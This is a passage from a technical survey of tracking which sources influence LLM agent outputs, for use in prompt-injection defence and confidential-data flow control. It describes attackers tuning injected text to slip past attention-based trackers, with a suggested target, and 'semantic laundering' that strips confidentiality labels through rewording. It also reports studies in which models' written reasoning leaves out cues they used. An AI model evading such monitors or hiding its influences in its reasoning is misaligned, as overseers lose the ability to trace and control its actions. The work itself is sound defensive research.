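These results show that a surrogate can recognise which sources fit an output, but the closed model may have used different ones. As with embeddings, the surrogate would give the same result for two closed models that produced the same sentence but relied on different texts. In Xu and colleagues' tests, three of the models read Nemotron's calls more accurately than Nemotron did, which would be surprising if the score depended mainly on what happened inside the model that wrote the output.

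Sightline takes a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor. RTBAS and the methods based on removal or replacement take 1.5 to 2.8 times as long, and GIF takes 7 to 14 times as long. If the agent runs on an open model, Sightline can record attention while the model writes, which adds about 2% to the generation time.

Long prompts take longer to trace. AttnTrace needed 19 to 44 seconds on documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, mostly because of its 30 repetitions. Many fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so a tracker has to recompute them.

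### Limits of the evidence

The miss rate is measured against the labels from the three frontier models. If a source influenced the output without leaving a visible sign, the labellers probably marked it as unused, so calibration doesn't include that influence among the flows Sightline could miss. The planted values avoid this problem, but they are the easiest kind of flow to find because the model copied them word for word.

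The prompts were partly artificial because most programs couldn't run without their own accounts and users. As with PRISM, a language model guessed the inserted texts from the code. Three of the researchers agreed that 95 of 100 guessed texts were plausible. When other models suggested new texts, the label stayed the same in 96–98% of cases. This supports the labels, but real inputs may still be longer, messier or more repetitive.

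All four test models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out their reasoning first. A reasoning model may read a source early, restate it in its written reasoning, and attend mainly to that restatement when it chooses an action. Sightline's direct measurement could then miss the source unless it treated the written reasoning as part of the output.

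The guarantee holds on average, so misses can concentrate in certain kinds of calls. In a test on Qwen3-8B with a limit of 5% of all true flows, Sightline missed 10.1% of those in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrects this imbalance. At a limit of 1%, separate thresholds kept the miss rate below 1% in every fifth, and Sightline still removed 42–61% of the spurious flows. Other groups, such as calls in a certain language or decisions about payments, would need their own calibration data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that stronger control over individual cases is possible when each case has independent repeated measurements, which an agent's log rarely provides.

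Calibration also assumes that future calls resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can break this assumption. Even if only 1% of ordinary flows score below the threshold, an attacker with a copy of the tracker can try many wordings of an instruction until one influences the agent and scores below the threshold. The AgentDojo attacks don't test this, because they were designed to mislead the agent, not the tracker.

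AttnTrace did test such an attack against its own method. An optimiser added text to a planted passage so that Llama-3.1-8B would still give the attacker's answer while attending less to the passage. The passage still received about three times as much attention as ordinary text, and AttnTrace identified it in every successful attack. This suggests that it is hard to influence a model without attracting its attention. However, Sightline's score may be open to a different attack. Attention in some heads lowers a source's score, so an attacker could try to attract more attention in those heads.

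## Evidence combined from several sources

Most tracking methods give each source its own score, but an output often depends on several sources together. For example, if two documents state the same fact, removing either one may not change the output, in which case both appear unused in a test that removes one source at a time.

### Three ways to combine sources

Suppose a web review and the company's own records both report that supplier K delivers late, and either would lead the agent to warn a colleague. The warning is *overdetermined* because each source is enough on its own. In cases of *joint necessity*, the agent needs every source. For example, it drops K only if it knows both the mean rating of 3.0 and the rule about ratings below 3.5. Many sources can also contribute a little each, as when another rule excludes any supplier with ten or more complaints and the agent has read 17.

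In this table, 1 means the source changes the agent's decision and 0 means it doesn't. The next example explains the Shapley value.

| | Review or records | Rating and rule | 17 complaints, ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Having one source alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each source | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/17 |

Leave-one-out misses both sources of the warning because either one alone is enough to produce it. If the confidential budget note appeared twice in the prompt, leave-one-out could likewise remove the label from both copies, and the agent would send the offer to supplier L as if it revealed nothing confidential.

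When the rating and the rule are jointly necessary, leave-one-out gives each full credit, so the credit for one decision adds up to 2. This doesn't affect the labels, since both stay. Methods that examine each source alone fail here. The rating contains no minimum and the rule contains no information about K, so neither entails the decision by itself.

Neither test detects the complaints, because the decision changes only if at least eight of them are removed together. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own as a key challenge in explaining complex events.

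Small contributions are also hard to see in a model's probabilities. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.5 without any of 20 texts, and each text adds 0.2 to its log-odds. The probability is 0.982 with all 20 texts and 0.978 with one removed, so the 20 leave-one-out scores add up to only 16% of the effect of removing all the texts. ContextCite works with log-odds, so it could in principle recover the 0.2, but its LASSO fit tends to set small weights to zero.

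### Three reviews and one decision

The reviews of supplier K gave 2, 3 and 4 stars. Without the 3-star review, the mean is (2 + 4)/2 = 3.0, the same as before. Leave-one-out therefore calls that review unused, although the model averaged it. The decision to drop K depends on the reviews in a different way:

| Reviews the agent has | Mean | Does it drop K? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| 2 stars | 2.0 | Yes |
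| 3 stars | 3.0 | Yes |
| 4 stars | 4.0 | No |
| 2 and 3 stars | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 stars | 3.0 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 stars | 3.5 | No |
| All three | 3.0 | Yes |

Starting from all three reviews, only removing the 2-star review saves K.

The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, also takes the smaller combinations into account. It adds the sources one at a time, records how much each one changes the result when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. Here the result is 1 if the agent drops K and 0 if it doesn't:

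| Order of arrival | 2-star review | 3-star review | 4-star review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

In the fourth order, the agent drops K after the 3-star review, brings it back after the 4-star review, and drops it again after the 2-star review. The three averages add up to 1, which is the difference in outcome between having all the reviews and having none. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the same property to divide credit among programs that search for documents.

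The values depend on what the agent does when it has no reviews. If it dropped unrated suppliers, the values would be 1/2, 0 and −1/2. The 3-star review would then have a Shapley value of zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a source went unused.

Each measure answers a different question:

| Question | 2-star | 3-star | 4-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a different rating here have changed the mean? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
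| Would the mean be different without this review? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would the agent have kept K without this review? | Yes | No | No |
| Could a different rating here, from 1 to 5, have saved K? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is its average contribution to dropping K? | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

To label the summary, a tracker needs the first row. All three ratings went into the mean, including the one that favoured K.

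### Causes that are not necessary

Lawyers and philosophers call removal the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match alone is enough to burn the forest down, neither match passes the test.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause allows other facts to be changed before testing whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the first match would have decided whether the forest burned, so the first match counts as a cause. To prevent misuse, they require that these changes leave the outcome as it was while the candidate cause is in place. They also exclude causes with unnecessary parts, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

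Under this definition, each match is a cause whether one match is enough or the fire needs both. The Shapley value also treats the two situations alike, giving each match 1/2. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes them by holding other facts fixed only at their actual values. If the fire needs both matches, each is a cause, but if one is enough, the two together are the cause and each is *part of a cause*. Similarly, if a candidate wins a vote by 17 to 2, any eight of the 17 supporters together form a cause, because the result would change if those eight switched sides.

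A tracker could adopt this idea by labelling every source that belongs to some smallest group whose change would alter the output. It would then keep the labels of both the review and the records in the overdetermined warning. But it would still leave out the 4-star review when explaining why the agent dropped K, although that review helped produce the mean of 3.0.

Halpern also discusses *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Removing her throw would not save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then hit it. Halpern identifies Suzy's throw as the cause by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hit and keeping it at "no" while removing her throw.

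Something similar may happen when two documents state the same fact and the model takes it from one of them. To apply Halpern's solution, a tracker would need to identify the part of the model's internal state that shows where the fact came from, and hold that part fixed.

### Database provenance

Database researchers have studied combined evidence for decades, in queries whose steps they can inspect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) summarises three kinds of provenance. *Where-provenance* records where a value came from, *why-provenance* records which inputs are needed to justify a result, and *how-provenance* records how the inputs combined.

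In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen represent how-provenance with polynomials. A *semiring* is a set of values with rules for addition and multiplication, such as the whole numbers from zero upwards. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains the notation: addition marks alternatives, multiplication marks joint use, 0 stands for absent data and 1 for data that is always available. The examples above become:

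- warning about late deliveries = review + records
- decision to drop K = rating × rule

A polynomial can also show that a derivation uses the same source more than once. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* gives the example 2r² + rs, which describes three ways to derive a result. Two use r twice, and one uses r and s once each.

Setting a source to 0 and the others to 1 shows the effect of removing it. The warning is still supported without the review (0 + 1 = 1), but the decision loses its support without the rating (0 × 1 = 0).

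The same formulas can combine secrecy labels if addition picks the less restrictive label and multiplication the more restrictive one. If the review is public and the records are confidential, the warning can be public, because the review alone justifies it. If the warning had depended on both sources, it would be confidential.

A plain set of labels doesn't show whether the output needed all of its sources or could have come from any one of them. *PUG* (2018), which describes a system for explaining query results, includes a semiring with this limitation. Its addition, which represents alternative sources, and its multiplication, which represents sources used together, do the same thing. Conservative merge is limited in the same way, since it joins the labels of alternatives as if the output had needed all of them.

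Averages need additional notation. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) shows how to pair each value with its source. The sum of the ratings becomes r₂⊗2 + r₃⊗3 + r₄⊗4, where ⊗ attaches each source to its rating. The 3-star review stays in this formula even though removing it would leave the mean unchanged.

### What carries over to a language model

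A database can build these formulas while it runs a query, but a tracker has to infer a model's dependencies from outside. The model may also have learned a fact in training, which acts like a "+ 1" in the formula because the model can still give the answer if every source is removed.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) adapt why-provenance by looking for a small part of a text that leads the same model to an equivalent answer. They call such a part *minimal* if removing any sentence from it changes the answer. They test the part they find, so it always reproduces the answer. When they instead asked three models to name the relevant sentences, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 53–74% of cases.

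Part of the evidence can be enough to reproduce an answer even when the model used more of it. Lin and colleagues point out that for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal part that gives the same answer. For the three reviews, the 3-star review alone gives a mean of 3.0, and so do the other two together, but the model averaged all three.

Simple database queries are also *monotonic*, meaning that more data never removes a result. The decision to drop K isn't monotonic, because the agent drops K after reading the 3-star review alone but keeps it if it also reads the 4-star one. To measure how often models behave monotonically, Lin and colleagues took minimal parts of documents and added random sentences from the same documents. On average, the answer stayed the same for 88–94% of these larger texts, depending on the model. The assumption that Siddiqui and colleagues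 use to skip combinations of documents is therefore usually reasonable for questions like those Lin and colleagues tested, but not safe for averages or comparisons.

### Duplicated content

Xu and colleagues prove that if a text occurs in several interchangeable copies, only removing all of them can change the output. To measure how much this matters, they built 400 groups of prompts. Within each group, they added zero, one or two extra copies of an inserted value, along with one unrelated text. They measured how well each method distinguished the original value from the unrelated text, using only groups in which the value appeared in every output.

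With no extra copies, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 92.9–96.6% across the four models. With two extra copies, the results were:

| Method | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Attention reading (Sightline) | 99.0–100.0% |
| AT2 | 88.2–99.6% |
| Replacement | 88.3–91.8% |
| RTBAS | 84.2–98.7% |
| AttnTrace | 70.6–95.9% |
| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4% |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 62.6–73.7% |
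| Leave-one-out | 54.0–68.8% |

Leave-one-out performed close to chance on some models. Replacement did better, perhaps because changing one copy makes it contradict the others, which can lower the probability of the original answer. Attention still works, probably because a model can attend to each copy more than to unrelated text, even if its attention is divided among the copies.

The high score for attention shows that Sightline recognises a value that appears in the output, but not which copy the model took the value from. If one copy is public and another confidential, Sightline may report both, and the output will keep an unnecessary secrecy label.

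Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents in which earlier researchers had marked the evidence for each answer. In 19.5% of their main sample, a required fact also appeared elsewhere. In a larger sample, the share was 54% for financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements.

They then covered the evidence and asked four models again, giving each one 25–32 questions that it had answered correctly and whose facts had copies. Covering only the marked passage left 76–94% of the answers correct, while covering every known copy left 20–53% correct. For 41–56% of the answers, covering only the marked passage suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact, but covering every copy showed that it did.

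When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on one of the models, the marked passage received about a third of the score it would have had without copies, while all the copies together received roughly the full score. A threshold that works for unrepeated facts can therefore miss every copy.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) avoids splitting credit between sources by counting only what each one adds to the rest of the prompt. This helps find unique evidence, but when several sources contain the same evidence, a taint tracker using this method would probably remove the labels from all of them.

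Copies aren't always interchangeable, because repetition can make a claim more persuasive. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to answer yes-or-no questions from reports. The prompts stated which reports only relayed an earlier observation. Under the study's probability model, a report from a source that has been right in eight of ten previous cases makes an answer 75% likely. A second, independent source with the same record would raise this to 90%, but a relayed copy should leave it at 75%.

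After standard training, eight relays still shifted the models' log-odds by about 1, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Training on matched examples with and without relays reduced the shift to about 0.1. A tracker should therefore record whether reports share an origin. For example, if three reviews repeat one customer's complaint, all three influence the agent, but they should count as a single piece of evidence.

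### Removing groups of sources

Testing sources in groups solves the problem of copies in principle, but the number of possible groups doubles with every additional source. Twenty sources form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible to compute only for small numbers of documents.

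A tracker can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the sources. With 20 sources, 100 orderings take about 1,900 runs if the model's decisions are deterministic. If a source has a true value of 1/3 and contributes either 0 or 1 in each ordering, the standard error of its estimate is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 100) ≈ 0.05. This is precise enough to detect a large contribution but not to distinguish a very small one from zero.

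Removing random halves of the prompt, as ContextCite does, becomes less effective as the number of copies grows. If there are three copies, a removal takes out all of them one time in eight. With ten copies, this happens only one time in 1,024, so 32 removals have about a 3% chance of ever taking out all ten.

Grouping similar passages first is more efficient. Yuan and colleagues used a model to write down the fact in a marked passage, find other passages that might contain it, and check each one. Covering the passages that passed this check reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% on three models, and covering all the known copies reduced it to 20–24%. Covering every passage with a matching number or phrase worked at least as well, but it covered three times the area, and only about 27% of the additional passages were real copies.

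The search can also look for a small group of sentences that is enough to reproduce the answer. Removing one sentence at a time from documents of about 9,000 tokens took Lin and colleagues more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer. Their tool, BLIP, first ranks blocks of text by relevance and searches for a short list that reproduces the answer. It then removes sentences from that list in batches, doubling the batch size after each success. The cost is comparable to that of answering the question once. However, one sufficient group may leave out other copies of the evidence that the model used, so the group's labels are safe only for an answer that the model has written from that group alone.

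### Secrets inferred from harmless facts

A combination can be more sensitive than any of its parts. Suppose that the budget note isn't in the prompt, but the agent has four other figures: a quarterly purchasing budget of 200,000 euros and three contracts worth 50,000, 60,000 and 42,000 euros. The company lets suppliers see any of these figures. If only one order remains, its ceiling is

200,000 − 50,000 − 60,000 − 42,000 = 48,000 euros

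If the agent works this out and tells supplier L, it reveals the confidential limit. Yet all four sources have labels that allow suppliers to read them, and the join of those labels does too, so even conservative merge would let the message through.

Database security researchers call this the *inference problem*. Solving it requires a policy that makes the combination confidential, so someone has to anticipate which combinations are sensitive. Better influence tracking wouldn't solve it, because leave-one-out can already find all four sources, since the agent cannot calculate the ceiling if any one is missing. How-provenance would help to enforce the policy by distinguishing a message that uses all four figures together, recorded as their product, from one that quotes a single contract.

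The recipient can also combine the facts. If supplier L already knows the budget and two of the contracts, revealing the third is enough. Averages carry the same risk. Suppose a company announces an average salary of 52,000 euros for ten employees and, after one leaves, 50,000 for the remaining nine. If the other salaries haven't changed, the person who left earned 10 × 52,000 − 9 × 50,000 = 70,000 euros. A policy that approves each average separately would allow this, so the policy also has to consider what the recipient has already learned.

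## Following influence across steps, memory and agents

An agent's action often depends on several calls, and the original source may no longer be in the prompt when the agent acts. In the purchasing example, the prompt for the call that produced the email to supplier L contained a saved summary but none of the three reviews. Sightline examines one call at a time, and Xu and colleagues leave the task of combining its results across an agent's steps to the software that uses them.

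### The influence graph

A tracker can combine its findings in a directed graph. Every source, model output, tool result, memory entry and action is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first reached the second. Arrows run only forward in time, so the graph has no loops.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a richer version of the graph, with nodes for events, such as a search or a handover to another agent, and nine types of relation. They derive a smaller graph from it that shows only the evidence for and against each claim. It leaves out causal influence, so a taint tracker needs the full graph.

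The following procedure builds the graph while the agent runs and walks back from an action before it takes effect:

```
after each model call:
    add a node for each separate part of the output
    for each part o and each text s in the prompt:
        if the tracker finds that s reached o, add s → o

after each tool run, memory write or memory read:
    add a node for the result
    add an arrow from each value the program used

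before action a takes effect:
    found = {a}; queue = [a]
    while queue is not empty:
        remove a node n from queue
        for each arrow m → n with m not in found:
            add m to found and to queue
    report every source in found
```

Only the model calls need semantic tracking, because ordinary code handles the other steps. The walk visits each node at most once. It continues past a source, because a web page may have an arrow from the search query that fetched it.

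Suppose that on the first day the purchasing agent also read a fourth web page, W, which mentions late deliveries but gives no rating. If the tracker makes no mistakes, the graph grows like this:

| Event | New node | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: model writes the summary | Rating of 3.0 | The three reviews |
| | Remark about deliveries | The first review, W |
| Day 1: program saves the summary | Saved rating | Rating of 3.0 |
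| | Saved remark | Remark about deliveries |
| Day 2: model writes the email | Choice of supplier L | Saved rating, company rule |
| | Offer of 47,500 euros | Budget note |
| Day 2: program sends the email | Email to L | Choice of L, offer |

Walking back from the email leads to the three reviews, the company rule and the budget note, but not to W, because the choice of supplier didn't use the remark about deliveries. If the whole summary were a single node, the walk would have included W. Walking back from the summary leads to the reviews and W but not to the budget note, so the company can share the summary.

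If one of the reviews turns out to be fake, the company can also follow the same graph forward from that review to find every output it should check again.

However, the graph contains only events that happened. If the reviews had led the agent to contact nobody, the graph would have no action to trace back from, even though a supplier waiting for an email could learn something from not receiving one.

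### How misses add up along a chain

The walk reaches a source only if the tracker has found every link on at least one path to it. If the tracker finds each link with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all n links of a single chain with probability pⁿ. The *union bound* gives a lower limit on this probability without assuming independence. The chance of missing at least one link is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one, so the tracker finds the whole chain with probability at least 1 − n(1 − p).

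| Links | p = 0.99, independent | p = 0.99, guaranteed | p = 0.95, independent | p = 0.95, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.97 | 0.857 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 | 0.599 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.80 | 0.358 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 | 0.077 | 0 |

The guaranteed figure is the worst case, in which no two misses happen in the same run. If the tracker misses either every link in a run or none, a ten-link chain survives as often as a single link.

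To keep the miss rate of a ten-link chain at 1%, the union bound requires a limit of 0.1% per link. Sightline's calibration method needs labelled flows from at least 999 separate groups of calls to set that limit, compared with 99 for a limit of 1%. Even then, a chain of unusually difficult calls could have a higher miss rate.

A tracker is more likely to connect a source to an action when several paths join them. If there are two separate ten-link chains and the tracker finds each link independently with probability 0.95, it finds all of a given chain with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, and at least one complete chain with probability 1 − (1 − 0.599)² ≈ 0.84. Long conversations often provide extra paths, because an early source stays in the prompt and can influence later calls directly.

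Spurious flows accumulate too. Suppose a tracker correctly clears an unused text in 60% of calls, roughly Sightline's result on three of its four test models. If the text stays in the prompt for ten calls and the errors are independent, the chance of clearing it every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. One spurious flow is enough to connect the text to the action if the affected output leads there. In practice, the tracker would probably give the same result for the same text each time, so fewer unused texts would be wrongly connected, but averaging across calls would correct fewer of the errors.

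### Gradual rewording and weak links

A tracker could avoid these chains by comparing the original source directly with the final action. That fails when a text changes a little at each step. Suppose each rewording has an embedding similarity of 0.87 to the version before it, and each one moves the vector in a new, unrelated direction. The similarity to the original after n rewordings is then 0.87ⁿ:

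| Rewordings | Similarity to previous version | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.60, each version passes when compared with the one before it, but the fourth version fails when compared with the original. If the changes all go in the same direction, similarity to the original falls to about 0.5 after only two rewordings.

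Comparing neighbouring versions keeps the chain intact, but it can also connect texts that no longer have anything in common.

Applying a threshold to every link causes a different problem when many small influences add up. Suppose an agent copies a web page into 20 notes and then writes a report in which each note accounts for 5% of the content. A tracker that ignores contributions below 10% deletes all 20 links from the notes to the report, even though the whole report comes from that page.

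The tracker can avoid this by storing the strength of each link instead of a yes or no. It multiplies the strengths along each path and adds the products, which gives 20 × 1 × 0.05 = 1 for the web page. This works for shares of content, but not for a decision that changes only when several sources are present together. Adding up many noisy estimates can also make an unused source look important.

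### NeuroTaint's memory graph

If the program saves a text to memory without its labels, it can no longer trace what influenced that text. On the second day, the purchasing agent's summary would then look like something the company's own agent had written, and a policy might treat it as trusted.

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool that Cai and colleagues built, keeps a graph that lasts from one session to the next. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, taint labels and session number. Each arrow records the label, the check that found the link and a confidence score. The graph handles memory in four steps:

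1. When the agent saves a text, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels in a metadata field beside it.
2. At the end of the session, it saves the graph and the list of labels to disk, and it loads them again when the next session starts.
3. When the agent retrieves the text, NeuroTaint restores the labels. It doesn't report a flow yet, because the agent may not use what it has retrieved.
4. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint runs its text comparisons and, if necessary, its language-model judge on the linked sources.

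In one test, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million for a project. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent includes the figure. The restored label connects the report to the original forecast.

On TaintBench, NeuroTaint detected 28 of 30 flows that crossed sessions or passed between agents, while FIDES detected 5. The tested version of FIDES kept no labels after a session ended, which probably explains much of the difference. A system using conservative merge could also save labels across sessions.

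NeuroTaint did less well when text was reworded several times, finding 35 of 42 flows. FIDES found 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cai and colleagues attribute NeuroTaint's misses to the repeated paraphrasing. NeuroTaint uses the graph to find candidate sources, then compares each one with the final tool call, so every rewording in between can lower the score.

TaintBench labels only the two ends of each flow, so a detector can get a perfect score without finding the steps in between. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for their survey and found none that evaluates a complete chain.

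### Semantic laundering between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call this *semantic laundering*. It happens when a model rewrites a text and the new version keeps the meaning but loses some of the labels:

labels(rewritten text) ⊂ labels(original text)

Their example starts with a secret project called Titan:

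| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" |
| First rewording | "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" |
| Second rewording | "Improved login security" |

A filter that searches for "Titan" catches only the original. A marketing agent that receives the last version gets no indication that a confidentiality agreement covers it.

Wu and Gong's defence, Distributed Sentinel, attaches a token to each message. The token identifies the source and lists its labels and restrictions, such as "no external audience". A digital signature prevents other programs from altering the token. Each agent has a companion program that intercepts its messages and tool calls. When the marketing agent tries to email customers, its companion checks with the research department's companion whether the source may go to an external audience. If it may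 not, the marketing agent's companion blocks the email without giving the agent a reason.

A message that combines several sources keeps all their restrictions, as in conservative merge. Repeated rewording therefore can't remove a restriction, but label creep is a problem here too.

Wu and Gong tested the system on 160 simulated policy violations and 40 legitimate actions:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
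|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 judging each action separately | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Without the tokens, Distributed Sentinel's F1 fell to 0.53. The full system caught all 20 violations in which information passed through several agents or tools. But violations make up 80% of the test, so a system that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.89. The reported precision and recall imply that Distributed Sentinel blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate actions.

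Before it can attach a token, the system also has to read the message and recognise which company records it refers to. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, this recognition step identified both the data and the recipient in all five messages that used exact names, but in only five of eight that paraphrased them. Rewording can therefore make the system fail before it creates a token. Wu and Gong attribute most of the remaining violations to this step.

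A mapper that names too many records can be safer than a more accurate one. In another test, a small Qwen model that Wu and Gong had trained for the task named exactly the right records in 24% of cases, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6. But fewer violations got through with the small model (2.9%) than with Claude (4.4%), because it more often included records that weren't there.

### Written reasoning as a record of influence

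Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the purchasing agent writes "K averages 3.0, which is below our minimum", a tracker could use this sentence to add arrows from the rating and the rule to the choice of supplier. Such sentences are less reliable the more often models leave out something that influenced their decisions.

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 40% to 90%. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

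Logging only the final answer loses much more. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers.

Agents get most of their untrusted input from tools, and their reasoning seems to be a poorer record of that input than of what the user writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models the same text about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

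All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and users for only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning had little effect.

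These rates don't directly measure missed influences. Answers matched the preference in 43–58% of the cases counted, and some would have matched it without the cue. The test also required the reasoning to state a decision, so mentioning the preference wasn't enough to count.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model used. That matters for judging the model's honesty, but a taint tracker can't identify a source from reasoning that doesn't mention it. The tracker can treat a mention as a lead to check with another method, but it shouldn't remove a label just because the reasoning doesn't mention its source.

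Reasoning text also needs its own node in the graph, because an instruction that the agent has restated in its reasoning can still cause an action after a defence has removed the original.

### Replaying a run from the middle

A counterfactual test can cover a whole chain at once. The tracker changes a source at the step where the agent read it, lets the agent continue from there, and checks whether the later action changes. The test also covers influence along paths missing from the graph. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to search agents by deleting one of ten search results at one step and rerunning every later step.

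The replay first has to return the agent to the step being changed. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that restarts the agent and supplies the recorded results up to that step, stopping if any call differs from the record. After the change, the model and its tools run live.

A replay that deletes a source has to regenerate everything that depends on it. Deleting a review from the purchasing agent's first day has no effect on the email if the replay keeps the old summary in memory. The agent must write and save a new summary without the review, then repeat the second day.

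*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly an old record becomes invalid. In about 360 runs on software-repair tasks, an agent switched to a different model partway through. After an early switch, 74–77% of runs diverged from the record at the next action, and the record remained valid for only 3–8% of the later steps. Removing one source will often be a smaller change than switching models, so the record may remain valid for longer.

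Some of this divergence is noise. Gonuguntla also restarted runs with the same model and random sampling turned off. One Qwen model still diverged from its own record in 90–96% of these control runs, and another in 50–53%. A replay with a changed source therefore needs to be compared with replays in which nothing changed.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an individual action by replacing it and running the agent to the end five times, then running it five times with the original action for comparison. The estimated effect is the difference in success rates. Its standard error can be as large as √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) ≈ 0.32, so a single test can detect only large effects.

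Many logs don't contain enough information for a replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six requirements:

- the exact version of the model
- its full input, including tool descriptions and relevant memory
- the sampling settings, or known limits on the randomness
- what any monitoring system could see
- the permissions and policies in force
- enough detail to recreate the tools and their effects

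### Finding the step that decided the outcome

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step at which an agent committed to an outcome. The method keeps the steps before a chosen point, regenerates that step and lets the agent continue. However, this also regenerates every later step, which can make an irrelevant early step look important.

Suppose the purchasing agent opens its files, chooses a supplier and writes the email. It chose L in the recorded run but would choose it in only 40% of new attempts. Opening the files doesn't affect the choice.

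| Step generated again | Later steps also generated again | Emails to L |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the files | Choice, email | 40% |
| Choosing the supplier | Email | 40% |
| Writing the email | None | 100% |

Repeating either of the first two steps changes the result equally often. Shah's rule picks the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which here is the choice of supplier. The tracker can then replace the texts the agent read before that step to find out which mattered.

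The rule picks only one step, even if two caused the outcome together. For such cases, Shah estimates Shapley values. In an artificial test, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so with probability 0.3. The run fails with probability 0.09 if both steps are generated again, 0.3 if one bad step stays fixed and 1 if both do. The exact value for each step is therefore

½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

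Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Repeating the run from each step separately gives effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total effect of 0.91. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on artificial examples with known answers.

Replays can also miss changes if the tracker checks only the end of the run. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three models repeat individual decisions from recorded runs. They executed each new action, followed it with the original later tool calls and final answer, and checked whether the task still succeeded. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task succeeded even though the new action or its immediate effect differed from the original. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the intended tool, so comparing tool names would also have missed the change.

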